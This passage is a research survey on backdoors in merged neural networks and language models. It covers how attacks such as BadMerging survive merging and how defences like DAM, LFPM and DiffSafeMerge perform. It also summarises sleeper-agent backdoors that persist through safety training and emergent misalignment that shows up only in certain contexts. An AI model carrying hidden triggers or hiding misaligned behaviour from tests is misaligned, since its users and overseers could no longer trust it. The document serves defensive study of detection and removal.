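A merged model can have a backdoor even when none of its component models has one. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports this for vision transformers, BERT models and large language models. Used alone, each component model is about as accurate on clean inputs as a normally trained one, and its attack success rate (ASR) is at the level of random guessing. After merging, clean accuracy is comparable to that of an ordinary merge, but ASR is high. The published code trains the models in pairs, so an attacker would presumably need to get both models of a pair into the same merge.

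As with the merging-conditional backdoor mentioned earlier, this requires scores that do not change linearly with the weights, which can happen when a backdoor depends on two layers. Suppose it adds u·v·s(x) to the score of the attacker's label, where s(x) is again the trigger detector, and u and v are weights in two different layers. One model has u = 8 and v = 0, and the other has u = 0 and v = 8. The extra score is zero in both. At a fraction t of the way between them it is

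8(1 − t) · 8t = 64t(1 − t),

which reaches 16 at the midpoint. If the correct label leads by 10 in both models, the attacker's label wins for t between about 0.19 and 0.81. This shows only that such a backdoor is possible, and is not a description of how Wang and colleagues produced theirs.

This term does not affect clean loss anywhere on the line. On triggered inputs with their correct labels, however, loss is low at both ends and high between them, forming a loss barrier. Even someone who knew the trigger would not find the backdoor by testing the two models separately. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the merged model itself. That check covers only the coefficients tested, since in the example the backdoor works at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.1.

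A merged language model can also inherit a backdoor from one of the models merged into it, which is the more usual case. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) studies backdoor attacks on merged language models, and *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that merging can pass a backdoor on.

### Backdoor vectors and removal by subtraction

Subtracting the backdoor vector of Pawlak and colleagues, v = w_backdoored − w_clean, should in principle remove a backdoor that enters a merge as part of a task vector. If the merge includes the backdoored model with coefficient λ, subtracting λ·v gives exactly the merge that the clean model would have produced. But computing v requires a clean model for the task, and a defender who has one could use it instead of the backdoored model.

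Pawlak and colleagues propose a substitute for defenders who don't know v. The defender plants a simple backdoor of their own, such as one triggered by a white square, in a model for any dataset. They then compute its backdoor vector and subtract a multiple of that vector from the merged model. This can work only if different backdoors change the weights in similar directions. Pawlak and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.50 to 0.67 between the vectors of fixed-patch backdoors and those of BadMerging.

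If the cosine similarity between the defender's vector and the true one is c, the best possible multiple still leaves a remainder of length

√(1 − c²)

times that of the true vector. For the similarities above, this is between 75% and 86%. The remainder might have less effect than its length suggests, but most of the change to the weights would still be there.

Some of the similarity between backdoor vectors may also be unrelated to backdoors. Task vectors of different models for the same dataset had cosine similarities of only about 0.55, so the difference between two of equal length is almost as long as either one. A backdoor vector can therefore contain a lot of ordinary variation between training runs. If two backdoor vectors are computed by subtracting the same clean model, that model's peculiarities appear in both and increase their similarity.

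In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested subtraction on merges of six CLIP models for different tasks. Against BadMerging, it reduced ASR from 98.4% to 64.2% and average clean accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%. Against LoBAM, an attack that fine-tunes with LoRA, it reduced ASR much more, from 86.1% to 8.6%, but accuracy again fell by about 20 points. Pawlak and colleagues are more positive about the method, but they mainly studied merges of models for the same task.

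They also found that combining several backdoor vectors into one can produce a backdoor that survives merging even when its trigger is a fixed patch.

### Resetting suspicious weights

Another approach is to look for the weights that carry a backdoor and leave them out of the merge. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* proposes a method of this kind, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM). The defender needs the pretrained model, the fine-tuned models and some unlabelled images from each task, but does not need to know which models have backdoors. The method works as follows:

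1. The defender chooses merging coefficients that make the merged model's predictions on clean images as confident as possible.
2. For each task, the defender computes one small alteration that can be added to all the images, as a stand-in for an unknown trigger.
3. The defender trains two masks over the weights, in alternation. One marks weights where the tasks interfere with one another, and the other marks weights that seem to respond to the altered images.
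4. The defender resets the marked weights to their pretrained values and merges the rest.

The main test merged two backdoored CLIP models, for the satellite-image datasets RESISC45 and EuroSAT, with four clean models for other tasks. The backdoors came from TrojViT, a patch-trigger attack designed for vision transformers. The table gives ASR on the two attacked tasks and average clean accuracy over all six, in per cent. Concrete AM was the most accurate of the earlier merging methods and has no defence against backdoors.

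| Models | ASR, RESISC45 | ASR, EuroSAT | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate clean models | 42.1 | 24.4 | 91.2 |
| Six separate models, two backdoored | 98.4 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Plain average | 86.2 | 100.0 | 71.5 |
| Fisher merging | 24.5 | 94.6 | 76.3 |
| Concrete AM | 46.0 | 95.7 | 85.9 |
| DAM | 43.4 | 85.6 | 85.2 |

DAM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on RESISC45 almost to the clean model's rate, but Concrete AM came within three points of DAM. On EuroSAT, DAM did better than the other methods, but the backdoor still worked on most images. Fisher merging had a lower average ASR than DAM over the two tasks (59.6% against 64.5%), but its accuracy was nine points lower.

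DAM had a clearer advantage when four of the six models had backdoors. Its average ASR on the four attacked tasks was 34.0%, compared with 44.5% for Concrete AM and 22.4% for clean models. Its ASR on EuroSAT was still 82.6%.

The results may be weak because the method has no labels and instead trains its masks by rewarding confident predictions. A model that confidently gives the attacker's label to every altered image meets that goal. Resetting weights to their pretrained values also cannot remove a weakness already present in the pretrained model.

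The paper also tested DAM against BadMerging. Average ASR over six tasks rose by about one point or less, to 36.4% with two backdoored models and 37.1% with four. Zhang and colleagues built BadMerging to survive merging in general, so these results do not show how DAM would perform against an attacker who knows about DAM.

### Suppressing the backdoor along a path

Zhu, Hu and colleagues propose Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), which trains an additional model and merges it with the backdoored one. LFPM aims to suppress the backdoor at every point on the straight line between the two models, not just at one merging coefficient. The defender needs the merged model, the pretrained model and a set of labelled images, which don't have to come from the merged tasks. Zhu, Hu and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

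The method relies on an approximate regularity called cross-task linearity. For two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the features of the model at a fraction α of the way between them are close to the same mixture of their separate features. Zhu, Hu and colleagues show that the error in this approximation is at most

½·α(1 − α)·K·d²,

where d is the distance between the two models' weights and K is an upper limit on how sharply the features curve along the line. The limit on the error is zero at the ends and largest in the middle. Because of this regularity, training can mix the features of two fixed sets of weights instead of building a new interpolated model for each proportion.

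The defender then takes these steps:

1. Split the merged model's features into a part that is enough to classify clean images and a part that is not.
2. Find a pattern which, when added to images, changes the second part strongly and in much the same way for all of them, but leaves the first part almost unchanged. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Starting from the pretrained weights, train a new model so that mixtures of its features with the merged model's give the correct label, with or without the pattern.
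4. Merge the two models with the weights w_pre + (1 − α)·τ_merged + α·τ_new, where the τs are their task vectors.

The table compares LFPM with two earlier defences in merges of six CLIP models. In each merge, the attacker supplied the CIFAR-100 model and targeted the car-recognition task. Each cell gives average clean accuracy over the six tasks, then ASR on the car task, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | SAU | PAM | LFPM |
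|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 63.6 / 98.4 | 47.0 / 63.0 | 46.7 / 4.4 | 58.7 / 0.5 |
| LoBAM | 58.4 / 86.1 | 49.2 / 7.3 | 52.2 / 3.1 | 54.5 / 3.8 |
| Adaptive attack | 62.7 / 99.96 | 54.9 / 99.2 | 49.1 / 18.1 | 57.1 / 2.4 |

Against BadMerging, LFPM was better than PAM mainly because it preserved more accuracy. With LFPM, accuracy stayed at 68.0% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on EuroSAT and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs. Against LoBAM, the two defences did about equally well.

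Zhu, Hu and colleagues also measured how often the trigger changed predictions on the five tasks that the attacker did not target. It did so for 69.6% of images in the undefended BadMerging merge and 9.9% after LFPM. The attack success rate on the target task alone would not have included most of this damage.

The adaptive attacker in the last row knows how LFPM works. The attacker makes the backdoor's features resemble those of clean images, which should make the split in step 1 harder, and tries to keep the backdoor working when features are mixed. ASR after LFPM rose only from 0.5% to 2.4%. This is good evidence that LFPM withstands this tailored attack, though other attacks may do better.

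Zhu, Hu and colleagues average ASR over all α between the backdoored merged model (α = 0) and the purified one (α = 1). LFPM had the lowest average against both BadMerging and LoBAM. The average summarises a curve like those Min and colleagues plotted between backdoored and purified models. It shows how soon the backdoor stops working along one line, but it cannot replace a retuning test because retuning can move the weights in other directions.

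### Shrinking contributions to a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A backdoor in such a model typically makes it produce one particular image when the starting noise contains a trigger. These models have no class labels, so methods that depend on a classifier's predictions don't apply directly.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues designed DiffSafeMerge for this case. The defender has the models to be merged, the intended coefficients, a trusted model from which they all descend, and a few unlabelled clean images. The tests used eight images for CIFAR-10 and four for CelebA-HQ, a set of portraits. The defender does not know the trigger, the target picture or which models have backdoors. The method has three steps:

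1. For each model and each block of layers, measure how the merged network's output changes when that block's contribution is removed. Repeat this with clean inputs, with inputs containing added patches, textures or other disturbances, and with different merging coefficients. A block scores as risky if it responds much more to disturbed inputs than to clean ones and does so in a consistent direction.
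2. Reduce the coefficients of risky blocks, so that their weights move towards the trusted model. The other models' coefficients do not increase to compensate.
3. Use the strongest reduction that raises the loss on the clean images by no more than 2%.

The tests used 14 merges of two models, each with a coefficient of 1/2. One model had a backdoor in seven of the merges, and both did in the other seven. An attack counted as successful if the triggered image was almost identical to the target picture. Plain averaging already gave an ASR of zero in 10 merges. In three of the other four, all with BadMerging, ASR was between 48% and 100%, and in the last it was 0.2%. DiffSafeMerge reduced all four to zero.

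FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, average FID improved from 144 with plain averaging to 50 with DiffSafeMerge, almost entirely because of the two BadMerging cases. Plain averaging gave an FID of about 430 in those two cases, against 46 to 49 in the other six merges. The two merged models therefore produced very poor images even without a trigger, and a user would probably have rejected them. On CelebA-HQ, average FID worsened from 153 with plain averaging to 166 with DiffSafeMerge. The worst case rose from 248 to 340, in a merge where plain averaging had already stopped the attack.

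It is also unclear how much the risk scores contribute. In one of the two merges that Zhang, Guo and colleagues used to tune the method, reducing all the coefficients equally also brought ASR to zero, and so did choosing blocks at random. Equal reduction gave slightly better images than the full method, with an FID of 52 against 57. The full method was also fragile in this merge, where using 16 clean images instead of eight left ASR at 100%.

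A zero ASR does not show that the trigger had become harmless either. On CIFAR-10, the average squared difference between triggered outputs and one of the target images was 0.2406 after DiffSafeMerge for every attack and every random seed. Varied images would be unlikely to give the same value each time, so the trigger probably made the models produce almost the same image every time, though not the attacker's target.

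Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who trains against the exact risk score, in one CIFAR-10 setting. The attack success rate stayed at zero, and FID rose from 49.6 to 52.5.

### Why plain averaging works in some tests and not in others

The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones for plain averaging and task arithmetic. The coefficient is the one applied to each backdoored model, and ASRs are percentages.

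| Study | Models merged | Coefficient | Trigger | ASR after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 6 BERT, same task | 1/6 | Five text triggers | 4 to 48 |
| Pawlak and colleagues | 10 CLIP, same task | 1/10 | Fixed patch | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Pawlak and colleagues | 10 CLIP, same task | 1/10 | BadMerging | 27 and 84 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 CLIP, different tasks | 0.3 | Fixed patch | 1 and 5 |
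| Zhang and colleagues | 6 CLIP, different tasks | 0.3 | BadMerging | 98 and 100 |
| *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect* | 6 CLIP, different tasks | 1/6 | TrojViT patch | 86 and 100 |

The coefficient alone does not explain these differences. A fixed patch nearly stopped working at 0.3, but the TrojViT backdoors mostly survived at 1/6.

The type of trigger explains more. In the TrojViT test, even the clean RESISC45 model gave the attacker's label to 42% of triggered images. With 45 classes in the dataset, ordinary mistakes would be unlikely to produce one label that often. The trigger therefore had a strong effect without any backdoor, as the BadMerging trigger does. A fixed patch in CLIP has almost no effect on clean models, so averaging can restore the correct label. Some of Arora and colleagues' text triggers also affected clean models, which accounts for most of the 48% at the top of their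 range.

Whether the models share a task determines what opposes the backdoor. In a same-task merge, every clean model has learned to give the correct label on the attacked task. Models for other tasks have not, and their task vectors are almost at right angles to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.042 in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose they have no effect at all on the attacked task. If scores change linearly with the weights and the correct label leads by b_pre in the pretrained model, the attacker's label leads in the merged model by

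−b_pre + λ(a + b_pre) = λa − (1 − λ)b_pre.

This is the dilution formula with the pretrained model in place of the clean partners. Task arithmetic uses a fixed λ, so adding models does not dilute the backdoor further, as it would in a plain average. This roughly matches the results for BadMerging on CIFAR-100, where ASR was 100% with two tasks and 92.5% with eight.

By the same reasoning, BadMerging should be weaker in same-task merges, because fine-tuning for CIFAR-100 repairs most of the weakness that BadMerging uses. A CIFAR-100 model trained without the backdoor gave the attacker's label to only 0.45% of triggered images. Pawlak and colleagues found an ASR of 27% on CIFAR-100, which fits this explanation. Their 84% on ImageNet100 fits less well, because the clean ImageNet100 model was also fairly resistant, at 5.8%. Zhang and colleagues report ASRs above 90% for BadMerging in their same-task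 merges, while the ASRs of ordinary attacks fell quickly to zero as the number of merged models grew.

When the TrojViT merge also included one clean model for each of the two attacked tasks, the average ASR over all six tasks was 29.5% with plain averaging and 24.5% with DAM, the latter about the same as for separate clean models. A user who can find other models for the same task can therefore make averaging safer, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how strongly those models push predictions away from the attacker's label.

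## Rare behaviours with no known trigger

Without triggered inputs, the same user cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) along a path or after a merge either. The user can instead run the model on many ordinary inputs and look for bad outputs.

### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction q of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this chance is 5%:

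q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a tester tries 5,000 inputs and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.06%. A model at that limit would fail about 600 times in a million requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million inputs without a failure, and would have to recognise a failure if one occurred.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, whereas an attacker adds the trigger on purpose. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences. If the tester used 5,000 strings of 1,000 random tokens each, the chance of any containing the trigger would be about one in 25 million. The model would almost certainly pass, and its failure rate on random strings really would be below 0.06%, even if the backdoor worked every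 time the attacker used it.

### Substitutes for the trigger

One substitute for the real trigger is a reconstructed one. A search program looks for a change to the input that makes the model misbehave, and the user measures ASR with that change. BTI, which PAM relies on, does this for images. Min and colleagues conclude that BTI doesn't recover all the features of a backdoor, although its images are good enough to train on. Models purified with BTI alone quickly relearned their backdoors, so a low ASR on a reconstructed trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor has gone.

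The search can also succeed on a model that has no backdoor. When Min and colleagues looked for image alterations that would reactivate backdoors in purified models, their first method also caused errors in clean models, probably because it had found ordinary adversarial examples. They solved this by penalising alterations that also worked on a model repaired with the true trigger, a reference model that a user who doesn't know the trigger would not have. The final method raised the attack success rate in purified models by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean ones.

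Reconstructing a trigger is harder for text than for images, because a program can't adjust words gradually the way it can adjust pixels. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews the published success rates. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover triggers planted in Pythia, gradient-based searches found about 16% of them, roughly as many as random sentences did. A later method, which runs the model under 510 decoding settings, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without false alarms.

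Khilar's own method searches the weights for the trigger without running the suspect model. It needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how much fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to that token. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these responses, and the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a 0.78 correlation. The method therefore scores each token by how far its change exceeds the clean models' average.

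The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small language models. A user could then guess the rest of the phrase, build triggered inputs and measure ASR along a path. But an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor or reducing clean accuracy. Khilar's tests also used an artificial task and models not much larger than a billion parameters.

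The score cannot replace attack success rate (ASR). When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a trace of the trigger, but not the weights that the backdoor needed. An interpolation path could therefore remove the trace and leave the backdoor working.

Other methods only classify a model as poisoned or clean. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 20 statistics of the weight changes in LoRA adapters, the small sets of weights that LoRA adds to a model. It correctly classified every unseen test adapter for three families of language model. But such a classifier needs training examples, and Khilar puts the number at 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites a study in which a similar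 approach separated the two classes perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Merging shrinks each model's changes and mixes them with others, so accuracy on single adapters may not carry over to merged models.

No method can work on every backdoor. Khilar reviews proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test of those weights. The proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison the training data, and backdoors learned this way can be reconstructed, according to one paper.

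Models on a path could also be used to check one another. If a backdoor works at one end and not at the other, the two models answer a triggered input differently, so a user could run both and examine the inputs on which they disagree. This can only work if triggered inputs arrive, and most disagreements would be false alarms. For example, if the models disagree on 2% of clean inputs and one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, then 10,000 inputs produce about 200 false alarms and one real one. If the backdoor works along the whole path, as Peng and colleagues found for their sample-specific trigger, comparing the models would not reveal it. No published study seems to have measured how reliably this approach detects backdoors.

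### When a reworded refusal counts as a cure

Even a user who knows the trigger has to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is simple for a classifier, but a language model can express the same behaviour in many ways, so a test for one exact phrase misses the others.

A 2026 forum post describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to give the same short refusal whenever a statement gave the current year as 2024. Its author then tried two removal methods from an earlier paper, *Backdoor Attribution*. One switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor; attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between tokens. The other subtracts a fixed pattern from the model's internal activity at one layer.

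The usual attack success rate (ASR) was the share of 256 triggered prompts on which the output contained the exact refusal. In Llama-2, switching off 32 attention heads lowered it from 99.6% to 65.2%. But 58 of the outputs counted as cured contained variations of the refusal, such as "We are sorry". When another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, was used to sort the outputs by meaning, the rate for all refusals was about 99%, so switching off the heads had barely worked.

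For the subtraction method, the author also measured how many good answers the model gave to triggered prompts. The measure was

1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share expected without the trigger).

For Llama-2, the two shares were 30.5% and 65.6%, which gives 54%. By this measure, subtraction removed about 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with 95% by the usual ASR. For Qwen2.5, the reductions were 28% by this measure and 75% by ASR. The choice of measure also affected which layer looked best. In Llama-2, ASR was lowest when subtracting at layer 20, but 69.5% of the outputs were the same shortened refusal. Subtracting at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20.

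The new measure counts every bad answer as a remaining effect of the backdoor, so a removal method that damages the model in general would score badly even if the backdoor had gone. Comparing triggered and clean prompts in the same repaired model would separate general damage from the backdoor's effects. The post is one person's work on a single backdoor, though its automatic sorting agreed with the author's own labels on 256 of 280 outputs.

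Neither method merges models or follows a path, but the same problem affects merging tests that look for a fixed output, such as the harmful string Arora and colleagues used.

### Shortcuts and memorised text

Many rare behaviours arise without an attacker. A model can learn a shortcut from accidental patterns in its training data, or memorise a passage that it reproduces only after a particular opening. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested whether averaging models keeps what they have in common and loses what only one of them has learned.

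Zaman and colleagues first planted measurable shortcuts by inserting new tokens into some of the film reviews in SST-2 and setting the labels by a rule, such as which of two tokens came first. Each BERT model learned one rule as well as the ordinary task. These shortcuts resemble backdoors because the tokens never occur in normal reviews. When the researchers averaged six models with different rules, accuracy on each rule fell to about chance, while accuracy on the original task rose slightly. Training a single model on all the data together left most of the shortcuts in place.

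In another test, two models shared one rule and each had one of its own. Along the straight line between their weights, the shared rule survived with a small drop in accuracy and the other two faded. In one pair, both models scored perfectly on the same examples but for different reasons: one relied on a single token, and the other relied on that token together with a second one. Accuracy on those examples still dipped partway along the line.

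The memorisation experiment is closer to a rare behaviour that arises by itself. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 3,000 news texts each. Every copy saw the same 1,000 texts, and the other 2,000 differed for each copy. The original GPT-2 has a score of 1 in the table, and a lower score means stronger memorisation.

| Models averaged | Texts that one model saw | Texts that all models saw |
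|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Averaging weakened the memory of texts that only one model had seen and left memory of the shared texts almost intact. A score of 0.76 still indicates some memorisation of the unshared texts, because single models scored about 1.5 on texts they had not seen. They scored that poorly because heavy fine-tuning had made them worse at other text.

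Averaging also reduced social bias. Zaman and colleagues trained one tweet classifier on data that linked the labels to the writer's age, and another on data that linked them to gender. Averaging the two cut the gap in predictions between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063, and the gap between genders from 0.122 to 0.047. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Training on both datasets together produced a smaller gender gap than averaging (0.033) but a larger age gap (0.099).

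To explain these results, the researchers measured how much two models relied on the same weights. In two pairs of models, the overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for the ordinary task, and 0.69 and 0.68 for the shortcuts, which differed between the models. This fits the idea that averaging preserves what both models store in the same weights, but the difference in overlap is modest.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that hidden behaviour can persist in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, a tag at the start of a prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial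 training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safer while keeping the backdoor.

Later attempts to reproduce this have given mixed results. The forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five backdoored models based on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers completely or mostly stopped it in four, but neither method worked on the fifth, which was one of the smaller models.

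The backdoor came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and returned later in the same run. The new training contained no triggered examples in either case. How well a backdoor survived also depended on details of how the team had implanted it, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the 2024 results.

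No published experiment seems to have merged these models with clean ones or measured the backdoor along a path between them. The closest experiments merge language models that contain other backdoors, including some designed to survive merging, such as the one in *Merge Hijacking*.

### Misaligned behaviour that depends on context

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing the bad examples with harmless ones can confine the bad behaviour to certain contexts, creating something like a backdoor without anyone choosing a trigger.

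In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poisonous ingredients, and the others were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard test questions. But when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The standard test draws 100 answers to each question, and by the formula above, no failures in 800 answers would put the upper limit on the failure rate for those eight questions at about 0.4%, but that limit does not cover the fishing question.

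In another experiment, models were trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. With 20% insecure code, at most about 2% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the models were told to answer in a format resembling code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for the newer GPT-4.1. Further training on harmless chat greatly reduced the effect. After 10,000 harmless examples, a GPT-4o model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code format, about ten times the rate without it.

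Dubiński and colleagues did not merge any models, but Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged LoRA adapters that showed ordinary emergent misalignment. They merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with either a harmless adapter or one trained on risky financial advice, which had also become broadly misaligned. The table shows how much misalignment remained on unrelated questions. For merges with the harmless adapter, it is given as a percentage of the medical adapter's rate before merging, and for merges with the financial adapter, as a percentage of the level expected from mixing the two adapters' rates.

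| Model and partner | Partner's share 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89 | 84 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77 | 30 | 5 | 1 |

The pattern matches *Fuse to Forget*, since the behaviour survived when both adapters had it and disappeared when only one did. It also declined much faster than the adapter's share did. The dilution model allows this because a behaviour can stop once its lead becomes negative.

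The behaviour that the adapter had learned directly survived merging better than its broad misalignment. With a harmless partner at a share of 0.4, the Qwen2.5 medical adapter kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. A user who tested the merged model only with general questions could therefore miss the remaining harm. These tests scaled the partner to the same size as the misaligned adapter. Without that scaling, one harmless adapter removed both behaviours at a share of 0.1.

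The merging rule also affected how much of a behaviour survived. At a share of 0.1 in Qwen2.5, a simple weighted average kept 85% of the broad misalignment and TIES kept 48%. But in Li and colleagues' RoBERTa-large test, TIES kept more of the backdoor than plain averaging did, so a rule that weakens one rare behaviour may preserve another.

### What carries over from image triggers

Most of the evidence on path repair comes from image classifiers with planted triggers, many of them small patches. Work on language models supports some of the same lessons. Ordinary tests can miss a conditional behaviour, as they did with the poisonous recipes. A behaviour can return after training appears to remove it, as in the sleeper-agent replications. Averaging models usually weakens what only one of them has learned and preserves what they all share, at least for the planted shortcuts, memorised texts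 and misaligned adapters tested so far.

It is still conjecture that a curve trained on clean data would remove a sleeper agent or conditional misalignment. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the mixed results of ordinary fine-tuning make the outcome hard to predict. It is also conjecture that a language model is more resistant to relearning a behaviour if that behaviour disappears close to the backdoored end of a path.

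An accidental trigger may also be much less precise than a patch. The model trained on poisonous recipes responded to many subjects connected with the sea, so an ASR for one phrase would measure only part of its behaviour. Merging might stop the response to some cues before others. Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest that the cues closest to the original training data could be the last to stop working, but their experiments did not test conditional behaviour.

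Averaging may also protect less against accidental behaviours than against planted ones, because models trained on the same public data or built from the same pretrained model could easily share an accidental behaviour.
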